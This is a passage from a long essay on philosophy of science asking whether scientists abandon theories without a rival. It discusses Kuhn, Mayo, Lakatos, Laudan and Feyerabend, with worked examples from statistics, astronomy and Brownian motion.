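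Maxwell tried more and more complicated models of the molecule, and then tried to prove that no internal mechanism could give the right answer. Kline reports that Maxwell judged the kinetic theory mistaken and beyond repair, and was discouraged because he had no idea what the correct account would be. The theory covered much more than Brewster's idea about the solar spectrum, and Maxwell had no rival theory to replace it.

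Yet Maxwell kept working on the theory and was still publishing on it in 1879, the year he died. Later physicists kept the theory's molecules but replaced its classical mechanics with quantum theory, which implies that at ordinary temperatures some of a molecule's possible motions take up almost no energy. Maxwell had discovered that something was badly wrong without having a rival theory, but he could not tell which part of the existing theory to give up.

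### Disbelieving a theory and working with it

Maxwell's persistence suggests Kuhn's best reply, that scientists can stop believing a theory without giving it up. In *The Response to Crisis*, just before he stated the replacement claim, Kuhn wrote that scientists faced with severe anomalies "may begin to lose faith" and consider alternatives, but that they "do not renounce the paradigm". Kuhn could accept everything Kline said about Maxwell's opinion of the kinetic theory, and add that Maxwell never renounced it.

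Present-day physics fits this reply. The statisticians Gelman and Shalizi (2010) point out in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that physicists agree that general relativity and the standard model of particle physics are both ultimately wrong, partly because the two are incompatible. Physicists reached this conclusion without having a replacement for either theory. Both theories are as broad in scope as any paradigm, so if rejecting a theory means ceasing to believe that it is strictly true, the claim that rejection requires a replacement is false. But physicists still use both theories, as Kuhn would have expected.

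Gelman and Shalizi say that Newtonian physics faced so many difficulties at the start of the twentieth century that it was clear "something would have to give", even though no one yet had relativity or quantum mechanics. Their examples include the ether experiments, the radiation from hot bodies and the orbit of Mercury. The list probably reflects some hindsight, since Kuhn denied that Mercury helped create the crisis. But Kuhn's own description of physicists in despair over quantum theory supports their main point.

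If the replacement claim is only about which theories scientists work with, it conflicts much less with Popper's view. Popper wanted scientists to look for refutations, but he could hardly object if they kept using a theory whose faults they knew.

Forbes and Brewster still look like counterexamples, since they dropped the absorption account. But they could do so because they still had the rest of optics. A scientist who drops a hypothesis can return to the paradigm and look for another hypothesis or problem, but one who drops the paradigm itself has nothing to return to. This would explain why scientists often abandon hypotheses without a substitute but seldom abandon paradigms that way, and it doesn't require saying that anyone who does abandon a paradigm that way is by definition no longer a scientist.

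Kuhn's claim that scientists reject a paradigm only when they have a replacement depends on being able to tell a paradigm from a hypothesis. He allowed that a revolution might involve fewer than twenty-five people, and there may not have been many more than that working on the dark lines in the 1830s. Gelman and Shalizi describe how Kuhn's picture of abrupt change can be saved by defining paradigms either so broadly that there are hardly ever any revolutions or so narrowly that any change of mind is a revolution. A historian can similarly make the replacement claim impossible to refute by deciding that whatever scientists dropped without a rival must have been only a hypothesis.

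### When scientists may blame the theory

Kline argued that scientists can reasonably reject a theory if its auxiliary assumptions are probable enough, but he said less about how they establish that probability. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, found an answer in normal science, the kind of research that Popper deplored. In *Ducks, Rabbits, and Normal Science* (1996), she pointed out that scientists doing normal science test hypotheses all the time. Kuhn's own examples include the conjectures that an unknown chemical contains the salt of a rare earth and that something in the diet made some laboratory rats fat. Kuhn said that failure in such a test reflects on the scientist, but Mayo thought it less misleading to say that the scientist's conjecture has failed.

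Her main idea is severity. A hypothesis passes a severe test if it survives scrutiny that it would very probably have failed if it were false. Suppose one of the bakers wants to check that the cellar stayed cold, and looks at a thermometer there once, at noon. A low reading is poor evidence, because she would probably have seen it even if somebody had lit a stove in the night. If she instead leaves a thermometer that records the highest temperature over two days, a low reading is good evidence, because a stove would have raised it. Only the second test is severe, and it supports the auxiliary assumption that the cellar stayed cold without needing a rival to the warmth theory.

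Mayo used this idea to explain why normal scientists should not blame the background theory whenever a conjecture fails. Mayo's reason is that the blame would usually be mistaken, though Kuhn's account can make their restraint look like mere obedience. Kuhn mentioned proposals to change Newton's inverse square law to fit the moon's motion, and said they would have changed the puzzle instead of solving it. The law turned out to be right, which supports Mayo's reason better than Kuhn's.

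The same reasoning allows scientists to blame the theory. Mayo agreed with the philosopher J. O. Wisdom that scientists first check the mathematics and the instruments, and look for accidental disturbances. As anomalies pile up, such faults become less and less likely to explain them all. Normal research eventually gives scientists good grounds to blame the fundamental theory.

Kuhn gave astrology as his example of a practice in which this could not happen. For centuries astrologers' forecasts often failed, and they could reasonably blame poor tables of planetary positions or the fact that few people knew the exact moment of their birth. An astronomer whose prediction failed could hope to find out whether the data or the theory was at fault, but an astrologer could not. On Mayo's reading, because astrologers had no way to choose among the possible explanations for a failed forecast, they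 learned nothing from it, and it gave nobody good grounds for rejecting astrology as a whole.

Rival schools of astrology also attacked each other's theories bitterly, but individual failed forecasts played very little part in these disputes. This is a fair answer to Popper and Watkins. They were right that a community without critics may keep a bad theory, but criticism helps only if people can test the explanations of a failure one by one.

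Severity is harder to judge for a large theory. To know that a theory would probably have failed a test if it were false, scientists need to know something about how it might be false. They can list the few ways a cellar might get warm, but nobody can write such a list for the ways a theory of gravity might be wrong. A theory may therefore pass tests that are severe for the errors people have thought of but useless for detecting others. This limits what scientists can conclude when a theory passes. They can conclude more when it fails, because they can work out how surprising the failure is from the theory and its auxiliary assumptions alone.

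### A test with no alternative

Statisticians do this with goodness-of-fit tests, which measure how well data agree with a hypothesis. The Particle Data Group's *Statistics* (2026), part of a standard reference work for physicists, explains that such tests make no explicit reference to alternative hypotheses. The best known uses a quantity called chi-squared:

> χ² = the sum, over all the measurements, of ((measured value − predicted value) / error)²

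Suppose a theory predicts 20 quantities, and nobody has adjusted any number in it to fit the data. Scientists measure each quantity independently. They know the typical size of the random error in each measurement, and the errors follow the usual bell curve. If the theory and the error estimates are right, each term in chi-squared will be about 1 on average, so the total should be about 20, give or take 6, but the scientists get 60.

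If all the assumptions are right, the probability of getting 60 or more is about 7 in a million. This is a p-value, which the Particle Data Group warns is not the probability that the hypothesis is true. Either something very unlikely has happened or at least one of the assumptions is false. The scientists therefore have good evidence of a mistake somewhere, even without a rival theory.

They don't yet know which assumption failed. A total of around 60 is unsurprising in any of these cases:

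- The theory is right, but the true errors are about 1.7 times as large as the scientists think. Correcting them would bring chi-squared down to 20.
- The theory is right, but the instrument reads too high every time, by about 1.4 times the stated error.
- The theory is right and 19 of the measurements are normal, but somebody copied the other one down wrongly and it is off by more than six times its error.
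- The theory is wrong.

The measurements might also not be independent. If half of each measurement's variance came from a single shared source, such as the temperature of the room, a total of 60 or more would occur about 3% of the time even if the theory were correct.

This is a quantitative version of Duhem's argument. The scientists can narrow down the cause by looking at the individual discrepancies. A copying mistake would show up as one very large discrepancy, and an instrument that reads too high would make most of the measurements exceed the predictions. But a theory whose predictions are all too low would also produce that second pattern, so the scientists would have to repeat the measurements with a different instrument to tell the two apart.

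Physicists often blame the error estimates when results conflict. Precise measurements of Newton's gravitational constant disagree by more than their stated errors allow. The international committee that recommends values for such constants multiplied those errors by 3.9 to combine the results, and did not treat the disagreement as a refutation of the theory of gravity.

Chi-squared can also miss a failure altogether. If all 20 measurements are too high, each by exactly its stated error, chi-squared is exactly 20, which looks like an excellent fit. But if measurements are equally likely to be too high or too low, the probability that all 20 will fall on the same side is about 2 in a million. Squaring the discrepancies removes their signs, so anyone who calculates only chi-squared will miss the pattern.

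The Particle Data Group notes that a test designed without a particular alternative in mind is usually less likely to detect that alternative than the best test for it. It therefore suggests using several tests that are sensitive to different features of the data. A rival theory helps because it gives people a reason to look in a particular place, but they need much less than a rival theory to think of checking the signs.

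### Checking models in practice

Gelman and Shalizi recommend the same sort of test for more complicated models. They fit a model to the data, use the fitted model to simulate new data sets of the same size, and compare these with the real data. If the real data look quite unlike the simulated data, something in the model is wrong. A statistician who only found the most probable model on a list might never discover that all the models fit badly.

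One of their examples is a study by Andrew Gelman and the political scientist Gary King of how redrawing electoral districts in American states affects partisan bias, the advantage that one party gets in a state's legislature beyond what its share of the vote would justify. Gelman and King began with the usual model, in which redrawing the districts shifts the bias by a constant amount. On a graph of bias after against bias before, the model implies two parallel lines, one for states that redrew their districts and one for states that did not.

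When Gelman and King plotted the data, the lines were not parallel. The line was much steeper for the states that had left their boundaries alone, which means that bias in those states tended to persist. Gelman and King gave up the assumption of a constant effect and only then fitted a model that let the slopes differ. The new model led to a completely different conclusion, that redrawing the boundaries mainly reduced bias, whichever party the bias had favored. The graph had refuted the first model before they specified another, and it also showed how that model was wrong, which a single p-value could not have done.

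According to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019), Gelman regards his approach as close to Mayo's, although she generally opposes the Bayesian methods he uses. They agree that the purpose of testing is to find particular errors. Gelman and Shalizi even accept the first half of Kuhn's dilemma, saying that every model now used in social science is false and that an analyst with enough data could reject any of them as firmly as desired.

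Gelman and Shalizi ask whether a model fails in a way that would spoil the conclusions they want to draw from it. A p-value can't show this, because in a large enough data set even a trivial discrepancy will have a tiny p-value. The unequal slopes mattered because the question was how redrawing the boundaries affects elections, and the model with parallel lines gave the wrong answer. Gelman and Shalizi don't offer a general measure of severity or conclude that social scientists should give up all their models. They judge severity for a particular purpose, which avoids many of the difficulties that Kuhn foresaw.

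Gelman and Shalizi consider themselves much closer to Popper than to Kuhn, but they liken estimating quantities within a model to normal science, and checking the model to finding an anomaly. They admit that Kuhn would have regarded most of their checking as puzzle-solving within a single paradigm. Their own example supports this, since Gelman and King gave up one assumption about the slopes of two lines but kept their statistical methods and their general ideas about elections.

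## Lakatos and Laudan on judging a theory only against its rivals

A goodness-of-fit test can reveal that something is wrong even when there is no rival theory, but it doesn't settle what scientists should do next. Imre Lakatos and Larry Laudan thought scientists could settle that only by comparing the theory with a rival. They agreed with Kuhn that scientists keep a theory until they have a better one, and they tried to show that this is reasonable.

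Lakatos (1922–1974) fled Hungary in 1956 and became a professor at the London School of Economics, where Popper also taught. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he thought the history of science counts against simple versions of Popper's view, because they imply that far too many scientists irrationally clung to theories they should have recognised as refuted.

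### The hard core and the protective belt

Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, distinguished refuting a theory from rejecting it. A refutation shows that the theories scientists are using, including those behind their instruments, are inconsistent with one another, while rejecting a theory means dropping it from science. Descartes had held that a whirling fluid carries the planets round the sun. In Lakatos's account, the elliptical shape of the orbits refuted this theory, but people rejected it only because of Newton's theory. Like Kuhn, Lakatos thought that if scientists had to reject every refuted theory, they would have to reject all of science at once.

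Lakatos therefore judged whole research programmes, each of which is a series of theories that share a hard core. The hard core consists of the assumptions that scientists in the programme decide not to give up, such as Newton's laws of motion and gravitation. The programme also has a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions, which scientists may change as often as they like. When a prediction fails, they blame one or more of these auxiliary assumptions.

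Lakatos used to illustrate this in his lectures with an invented story about a planet that strays slightly from its predicted path. A Newtonian astronomer proposes that a small unknown planet is pulling on it, works out where that planet must be, and asks for a bigger telescope. When nobody finds the planet, the astronomer suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding it, and sends up a satellite to look for the cloud. The satellite detects no cloud, so the astronomer blames the theory behind the satellite's instruments. No one in the story concludes that Newton was wrong. Mayer (2012) points out that real astronomers reasoned in much the same way when they found Neptune.

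In the 1968 version, Lakatos considered the astronomer's work a great success because each proposal predicted something new and the last one might be confirmed. In another version, reproduced on the geology website MantlePlumes, either somebody invents another assumption or the affair is forgotten in old journals. The astronomer is equally stubborn in both versions, and whether that was sensible depends on whether any of the new predictions came true.

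Lakatos also explained why scientists can ignore anomalies without being careless. A good programme includes a plan for building increasingly realistic models, and the plan does not depend on known discrepancies. Newton began with a single planet, treated as a point, moving round a fixed sun. His own third law ruled this out, because the planet must also pull on the sun, so he let both move. He then added more planets, turned the points into balls, and only later let the planets pull on one another. Newton already knew that the early models were false, so he would have learned nothing useful from seeing them refuted.

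The hard core is the least convincing part of this account. Allan (2016), in *Imre Lakatos*, reports Alan Musgrave's objection that Newtonians never decided to treat their laws as irrefutable. Clairaut and Euler's readiness to change the law of gravity in the 1740s supports this objection. Allan suggests that Newtonians usually kept the inverse square law because it made geometrical sense, since an influence that spreads evenly from a point covers a sphere whose area grows with the square of the distance. If so, they had a reason for protecting the law and could have been persuaded to give it up by a good enough reason.

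### When a better theory falsifies a worse one

Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, stated his rule exactly. Scientists may regard a theory T as falsified if and only if someone has proposed another theory T′ that meets three conditions:

1. T′ has excess content: it predicts new facts, which T makes improbable or rules out.
2. T′ explains everything that T had successfully explained, within the limits of observational error.
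3. Observation has corroborated some of the excess content.

"Prediction" here includes facts that people already knew, so Einstein's theory could get credit for Mercury's orbit.

Lakatos judged the successive versions of a single programme in a similar way. When scientists keep changing the protective belt to deal with anomalies, the resulting series of versions is theoretically progressive if each new version predicts some new fact, and empirically progressive if some of those predictions come true. The programme is progressing if the series meets both conditions and degenerating otherwise. In the 1968 paper he asked for new predictions at every step but only occasional successes, which leaves scientists considerable room to persist with a programme.

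Lakatos thus kept Kuhn's tolerance of anomalies but not his idea of crisis, which he called a psychological notion, a "contagious panic". He complained that Kuhn had given no rational cause for a community to lose confidence at one time rather than another. Lakatos judged a programme by whether it was progressing or degenerating, regardless of how confident its community was.

Lakatos's statement that nothing is falsified before a better theory appears is partly a definition, since he used "falsified" to mean that something better had replaced the theory. But he also argued that scientists who refute a theory without having an alternative have shown only that they could not think of an assumption that would rescue it. This is logically correct, but it doesn't follow that a rescue is likely. Kline's reply to Kuhn, that people can have good reason to think a theory false without having proved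 it, also applies here.

### Laudan's anomalous problems

Laudan, an American philosopher, made comparison even more important in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). He thought of theories as attempts to solve problems. Moser (1991), in *Scientific Rationality and Progress*, sets out his three kinds of empirical problem:

- A solved problem is one that some theory has solved.
- An unsolved problem is one that no theory has solved.
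- An anomalous problem for a particular theory is one that this theory has not solved but a rival has.

An unsolved problem therefore counts against a theory only when a rival solves it. Neither the theory nor the facts need to have changed. Caamaño-Alegre notes in *Making Sense of Non-Refuting Anomalies* that Kuhn did not require a rival to solve a problem before it could count against a theory.

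In another respect Laudan's idea is broad, because an anomalous problem need not contradict the theory. Geologists who believed the continents had never moved could not explain why their coastlines fit together so well. The fit did not contradict their theory, but Laudan counted it against the theory because a rival explained it.

A rival's success matters so much partly because people often can't tell which theory ought to have solved a problem until somebody solves it. In the nineteenth century, biologists, chemists and physicists all tried to explain Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid, and it was unclear whose theory it counted against. Some facts may need no explanation at all. Kepler thought he could derive the relative sizes of the planets' orbits from the regular solids of geometry, but astronomers now think the sizes might well have been different.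 A rival's solution shows that a problem can be solved and what sort of theory can solve it.

Laudan scored theories roughly as follows, with each problem weighted by its importance:

> effectiveness = solved empirical problems − anomalous problems − conceptual problems

A theory has a conceptual problem if it is inconsistent, too vague, or hard to reconcile with other well-founded theories. All appraisal is comparative, so a theory's score matters only relative to those of other theories.

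This would put new theories at a disadvantage, because they have had little time to solve problems. Laudan therefore distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. Scientists should accept the most effective theory, but they may reasonably work on one that is improving faster than its rivals. Laudan (1981), in *The Philosophy of Progress*, said that it would have been irrational to accept Alfred Wegener's theory of drifting continents in the 1930s, but that scientists may explore theories that do not yet deserve acceptance.

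### Newton against the vortices

The dispute between Newton's followers and the defenders of Descartes's whirling fluid, or vortices, shows what difference a rival makes to the count. Here is a simplified list of four problems as they stood in about 1740:

| Problem | Newton | Vortices |
|---|---|---|
| The planets move in ellipses | Solved | Not solved |
| The earth is flattened at the poles | Solved | Not solved |
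| The planets all go round the same way, in nearly the same plane | Not solved | Solved |
| The moon's perigee takes about nine years to go round | Not solved | Not solved |

The vortex theory easily explained why the planets all orbit in the same direction, because a single whirlpool would carry them all one way. Newton's laws did not explain this, since they would work just as well if half the planets orbited in the opposite direction.

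If each problem has the same weight and conceptual problems are left out, the scores are:

| | Solved | Unsolved | Anomalous | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newton, counted alone | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Newton, with the rival | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vortices, counted alone | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Vortices, with the rival | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

Newton's theory comes out ahead either way, but when the two theories are compared, the weaknesses of both count. The vortex theory loses two points because it could not solve two problems that Newton had solved. Newton's theory loses one because, unlike the vortex theory, it did not explain why the planets all orbit in the same direction, although it made no false prediction about this.

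The moon's perigee counts against neither theory, which seems wrong, because the discrepancy soon led Clairaut to propose changing the law of gravity. Mercury's orbit raises the same difficulty, and Caamaño-Alegre reports that Musgrave used it as a counterexample in *Problems with progress* (1979). Astronomers had good reason to take Mercury's orbit seriously before Einstein explained it, but by Laudan's definition it was not yet an anomalous problem.

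Caamaño-Alegre proposes dropping the requirement of a rival. On her view, a fact that a theory can't explain counts against it if the fact closely resembles, or has a close causal connection with, the facts the theory is meant to explain. A theory about the forces that govern orbits should help explain their direction, and Newton asked in his *Opticks* why the planets all move the same way. Her criterion works well for the planets but is harder to apply to the continents, where she argues that any likely explanation of the matching coastlines would involve changes in the earth's crust. That is obvious to someone who has heard of continental drift, but it may have been less obvious to a geologist who thought the match was a coincidence.

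The count also depends on how the problems are divided. If the planets' common direction and their common plane count as separate problems, each theory has two solved problems and two anomalous ones, so both score zero. Laudan admitted that he still needed clear rules for telling problems apart and for weighting them.

Lakatos's rule gives the stranger result that Newton's theory apparently could not have falsified the vortex theory until more than a century after the *Principia*. His second condition requires the better theory to explain all the successes of the old one, and in 1740 Newton's theory did not explain why the planets all orbit in the same direction. Laplace supplied an explanation in 1796, when he proposed that the sun and planets had formed from a single rotating cloud of gas. Laudan thought this condition unrealistic, and his scoring lets a new theory lose some of the old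 one's successes if it gains enough others. He also pointed out that every theory has infinitely many consequences, which makes it hard to say which of two theories has more content, whereas the problems a theory has solved are finite in number.

Scientists may not choose between theories the way Laudan said they do. According to *Laudan's Problem Solving Model* (1993), chemists between 1840 and 1885 preferred Liebig's theory of acids to Lavoisier's, even though Liebig's had three major conceptual problems and Lavoisier's had one. This doesn't refute Laudan by itself, because Liebig's theory may have solved more empirical problems.

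### Judging a programme before it is over

Lakatos held that a programme that has suffered defeats can recover, however late, by making a new prediction that comes true. He admitted that people recognise an experiment as crucial only with hindsight, often decades later. Thomas Young claimed in 1802 that his double-slit experiment decided between the wave and particle theories of light, but others agreed only after Augustin Fresnel had developed the wave theory much further.

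His own favourite case of justified stubbornness shows how serious this is. In 1815 the English chemist William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's is about 35.5, but Prout's followers blamed impurities and spent decades inventing better ways to purify chemicals. In 1860, after very careful measurements, Jean Stas concluded that the idea had no foundation. William Crookes suggested in the 1880s that some atomic weights might be averages, but his theories about how to separate the components were false.

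Crookes was right about the averages. Ernest Rutherford's school later established that atoms can behave identically in chemical reactions and still differ in weight. About three quarters of chlorine atoms have a weight close to 35 and the rest a weight close to 37, which gives

> (3 × 35 + 37) / 4 = 35.5

Lakatos concluded that there had never been any reason to eliminate Prout's programme. By 1890, however, it had been failing to explain chlorine for 75 years, and the latest attempts to rescue it had failed too. A chemist who gave it up then would have been wrong, but could not have used Lakatos's standard to distinguish it from a programme with an equally bad record and a false core, which it would have been right to give up. Watkins complained that historians can identify Kuhn's intolerable amount of failure only afterwards. The same is true of a degenerating programme, if "degenerating"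 means that it will not recover.

### A theory with no competitors

Suppose the bakers have known about the risen dough in the cellar for thirty years, and nobody has another explanation. On Laudan's definition, the warmth theory has no anomalous problems until the brewer explains the risen dough by yeast. A theory's failed predictions cannot count as anomalous problems until somebody invents a competitor, however badly the theory does.

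This differs from the recognition claim. The bakers can see perfectly well that the cellar is a problem. Laudan's point is about whether it counts as an objection, not about whether anyone notices it. (Feyerabend went further, holding, as Merritt (2021), in *Feyerabend's rule and dark matter*, puts it, that people can recognise some anomalies as refutations only by developing alternatives.)

Laudan does let one kind of problem count against a theory even when it has no rival. If the bakers no longer agree on what the warmth theory claims, the theory has become vague, which is a conceptual problem. But a clear and consistent theory can still be false.

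Laudan thought that nobody could recognise a true theory, so science should aim at solving problems, and for that it is enough to know which of the available theories solves them best. This is sensible advice for choosing between theories, but a baker deciding whether to leave tomorrow's dough in the cellar needs to know whether to trust the theory she has. The dough that rose there last week is relevant to that decision whether or not anyone has proposed a rival theory.

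A defender of Lakatos has a better reply, which is that his test for a degenerating programme needs no outside rival because it compares each version of a theory with the one before. Suppose one baker says that dough rises because kneading stores warmth in it. Unkneaded dough should then stay flat in a cool cellar, but it rises. A second baker says that the cellar is warmer than it feels, but a thermometer shows that it isn't. A third says that cellar dough is an exception, which predicts nothing new. The bakers can see from these revisions that their theory is in trouble before anyone proposes yeast as a rival explanation.

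Astronomers had such a record for Newton's theory. They had assumed an unseen planet to explain the motions of both Uranus and Mercury, and had found Neptune but not Vulcan. By the end of the nineteenth century they had good reason to rely on Newton for Uranus and to be careful about Mercury, though they had no other theory of gravity to prefer. They could also look for ever smaller failures. Smith describes in *Closing the Loop* how, as telescopes improved in the eighteenth century, the observations that mattered for Newton's theory became the small departures of planets and satellites from Kepler's orbits.

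A theory's record can also show how strongly a success supports it. Worrall, in *Theory Change in Science*, argues that a known fact strongly supports a theory when it follows without assumptions tailored to that fact. For example, planets sometimes seem to stop and go backwards, and in Copernicus's theory this follows simply from the earth overtaking them or being overtaken by them. Anyone who knows how scientists chose their assumptions can check whether they were tailored to the fact, without comparing the theory with a rival.

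So the reply answers the charge that a theory without rivals can never be rated poorly, but it does less to justify rejecting the theory. Prout's programme also had a bad record in 1890, though its central idea was roughly right. A record of failure is a good reason to stop relying on a theory where it has failed and to look for another, but it doesn't show whether the fault is in the hard core or in an assumption nobody has thought to question.

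The test also depends on people trying to explain their anomalies. Lakatos called a series of theories degenerating when scientists kept changing the protective belt and the changes led to nothing new. If the bakers ignore the cellar and go on baking upstairs, they produce no series of theories to judge. Lakatos allowed scientists to set anomalies aside while they did other work. A community that tries to explain its anomalies and fails will therefore have a worse record than one that never tries.

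## Feyerabend's case that some refuting facts stay hidden without a rival

Scientists sometimes ignore anomalies they know about. Paul Feyerabend (1924–1994) argued that they can also miss facts that refute their theory, however diligently they work, because only a different theory can show why those facts matter or how to test them. He concluded that scientists should develop rivals to a successful theory before it is in any trouble.

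Feyerabend studied under Popper in London and then taught at Berkeley, where he and Kuhn argued about science in 1960 and 1961. He first published the argument about hidden facts in 1962, when he was still close to Popper and before he became famous for the slogan "anything goes".

### Why collecting facts may not be enough

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Feyerabend*, the idea came out of a dispute about quantum theory. The physicists David Bohm and Jean-Pierre Vigier had suggested that a hidden fluid causes the apparent randomness of quantum events, and critics accused them of bringing untestable metaphysics into physics. They replied that atoms had been just as hidden until Einstein worked out how to test for them. Feyerabend generalised this defence of an unpopular theory into an argument for developing many theories.

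Feyerabend, in *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism*, attacked the demand that new theories agree with accepted ones. Observations test only part of a theory, and only within some margin of error. Under Galileo's law, for example, falling bodies accelerate at a constant rate, while Newton's theory implies that the acceleration decreases with height, by about three parts in 100,000 at the top of a 100-metre tower. Nobody in Galileo's time could have measured a difference that small, so every observation that supported Galileo's law supported Newton's theory equally well. Anyone who rejected Newton's theory for contradicting Galileo's law would have favoured the older theory merely because it came first.

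In *Against Method*, Feyerabend imagined a working scientist replying that inventing alternatives to a theory that fits the facts takes time and money, and produces another theory that fits them no better. It would be more useful, the scientist might add, to collect new facts, which will either support the accepted theory or show where it goes wrong. Feyerabend thought this reply depended on what he called the autonomy principle, the unstated assumption that the facts relevant to a theory are available whether or not anyone considers alternatives to it. He believed this was false, and that some facts "cannot be unearthed except with the help of alternatives".

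Suppose the bakers notice that dough weighs slightly less after it has risen. They assume that it has dried out a little and don't investigate. The brewer expects yeast to give off gas, and so has a reason to seal the dough under a jar and collect whatever comes out. The bakers had jars and could have done the same, but the warmth theory gave them no reason to.

The bakers did not see that the lost weight was relevant to their theory. Even if they had suspected it, they would still have needed a way to show that drying was not the cause. Feyerabend thought that either seeing the relevance or ruling out drying might require a rival theory.

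### The disagreement with Kuhn

Kuhn expected normal science to turn up the important anomalies by itself, and he thought rivals were useful mainly after that, during a crisis.

Feyerabend read a draft of Kuhn's book and replied in several very long letters. His main objection, according to Chang's *Feyerabend and Kuhn on Monism and Pluralism* (2024), was that normal science finds anomalies only in certain directions, because a community working on a single paradigm will never carry out the tests that only an alternative would suggest. Feyerabend added that if Kuhn valued revolutions, he ought to welcome anything that brought a crisis on sooner, including new theories.

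Feyerabend, in *Consolations for the Specialist*, nevertheless accepted much of Kuhn's defence of stubbornness. Theories can improve, experimenters make mistakes, and the sciences on which a test depends may lag behind the theory. Feyerabend therefore thought that scientists should keep a promising theory despite contrary evidence, while others developed alternatives. Kuhn thought these activities alternated, but Feyerabend thought they happened simultaneously, and pointed out that nineteenth-century physicists had at least three incompatible approaches, based on mechanics, on heat and on electromagnetism.

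Kuhn had already written that a rival can make an anomaly worse, and that Copernicus's proposal deepened the crisis in the old astronomy. Feyerabend asked why, in that case, scientists should wait for a crisis before developing rivals. Kuhn could answer that most anomalies turn out to be harmless and that scientists have limited attention. But this answer assumes that scientists will find the important anomalies even without a rival, which Feyerabend denied.

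### What Brown saw and what the second law forbids

Feyerabend's main example was Brownian motion. In publications of 1828 and 1829, the Scottish botanist Robert Brown described tiny particles in water that never stopped jiggling. He had first noticed them while studying pollen, but found that powdered glass and rock behaved the same way, so the particles were not alive.

The motion seems to conflict with the second law of thermodynamics, which Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson formulated in the 1850s. In its strict form, the law states that the entropy S of an isolated system never decreases:

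> ΔS ≥ 0

One consequence is that nobody can extract work from the heat of something at the same temperature throughout. A ship, for instance, cannot run its engines by cooling the sea. Physicists call a machine that could do this a perpetual motion machine of the second kind. It would not create energy, so conservation of energy does not rule it out.

Suppose a sealed drop of water, at the same temperature throughout, contains a grain a thousandth of a millimetre across. If someone pushed the grain, friction with the water would stop it in well under a millionth of a second and turn its energy into heat. Yet the grain keeps moving indefinitely, and sometimes it rises against gravity.

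On the kinetic theory, which treats heat as the motion of molecules, the explanation is that water molecules hit the grain from all sides and the blows don't quite balance. The grain takes a little heat from the water, turns it into motion, and gives it back through friction. Whenever water at temperature T loses an amount of heat Q to the grain's motion, the entropy falls by Q/T for a moment. The strict law forbids even this. (Physicists now treat the law as statistical. Such decreases are common on a tiny scale but average out, and no one can run an engine on them, so Feyerabend's description of the grain as a perpetual motion machine is a bit grand.)

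### Why a direct test was so difficult

Feyerabend asked how anyone could have refuted the strict law by studying the grain without using the kinetic theory. They would have had to trace the grain's exact path to work out how much energy it gained and how much it used in pushing through the water. They would also have had to measure the heat leaving the water and show that it matched this energy.

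A rough calculation shows why the second measurement was hopeless. At room temperature the grain's energy of motion averages about 6 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If all of it came from a cube of water a hundredth of a millimetre wide, the cube would cool by little more than a trillionth of a degree. The physicist Marian von Smoluchowski judged in 1912 that the heat measurements then available could not detect such energy fluctuations.

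The grain's path was no easier to measure. Its true speed is a few millimetres per second, but its direction changes too quickly for anyone to follow through a microscope. Someone who records the position once a second sees a shift of about a thousandth of a millimetre, and so calculates a speed thousands of times too low. Looking more often doesn't solve the problem, because the apparent speed doubles each time the interval is cut to a quarter, down to the shortest intervals a microscope can resolve.

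In a footnote, Feyerabend mentions that F. M. Exner measured the speed of Brownian particles in 1900 and found it to be orders of magnitude lower than the kinetic theory implied, which seemed to show that molecules could not be causing their motion. Einstein later explained that the speed Exner had measured did not correspond to any real property of the particle. The footnote supports Feyerabend better than the argument in the main text does, because it shows that the obvious measurement led people away from the right answer and that they needed a theory to know what to measure.

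### Einstein's prediction and Perrin's measurements

In 1905 Einstein was looking for evidence that atoms exist. He worked out from the kinetic theory that particles visible under a microscope ought to move about in a liquid, and he later wrote that he had not known that such motion was already familiar. He ignored the speed and calculated how far a particle is likely to get from its starting point. Because steps in opposite directions partly cancel, the average of the squared distance grows in proportion to the time:

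> average of x² = 2Dt, where D = RT / (6πηaN)

Here x is the distance moved along one direction in time t, R is the gas constant, T is the absolute temperature, η is the viscosity of the liquid, a is the particle's radius, and N is Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole.

Einstein's example was a particle a thousandth of a millimetre across, in water at 17°C. He took the viscosity to be 0.00135 pascal-seconds and N to be 6 × 10²³, which makes D about 3.2 × 10⁻¹³ square metres per second. The average squared distance after one second is then about 6.3 × 10⁻¹³ square metres, and its square root, the typical distance, is 0.8 thousandths of a millimetre. After a minute, the typical distance is only about eight times as great, at about 6 thousandths of a millimetre.

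Sirtes and Oberheim point out in *Einstein, Entropy and Anomalies* that Einstein knew what either result would mean. If the motion was as he predicted, classical thermodynamics was not exactly true even of things visible under a microscope. If his prediction was wrong, there was a weighty argument against the kinetic theory.

Jean Perrin tested the prediction in Paris between 1908 and 1911. He prepared grains of nearly equal size from gamboge, a yellow resin, and he and his assistants marked the positions of single grains at regular intervals, often every 30 seconds. They measured everything else in Einstein's formula and used it to calculate Avogadro's number, N. The distances the grains moved gave a value of about 6.9 × 10²³, and the rotation of larger grains gave about 6.5 × 10²³.

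Perrin also counted how many grains floated at different heights. If heat keeps them up against gravity, they should thin out with height as the air does. For every 100 grains near the bottom, he found 47, 23 and 12 at successive levels 0.03 millimetres apart, where the theory gave 48, 23 and 11. From these counts he calculated N to be about 6.8 × 10²³. All three results were somewhat higher than the modern value of 6.02 × 10²³. But they agreed well with one another and with estimates from quite different phenomena, such as the viscosity of gases.

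The most prominent convert was the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald. He had led the energeticists, who wanted to base physics and chemistry on energy and do without atoms, and he had accused atomists of inventing pseudo-problems. In 1909 he accepted that matter is made of separate particles, citing the work on Brownian motion and J. J. Thomson's counting of charged particles in gases. The mathematician Henri Poincaré, who had been undecided in 1904, declared in 1912 that atoms were real. In the same year Smoluchowski wrote that the second law, as Clausius and William Thomson had stated it, was surely wrong. Physicists kept the law for systems large enough that the fluctuations don't matter.

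### The dispute over Gouy's experiments

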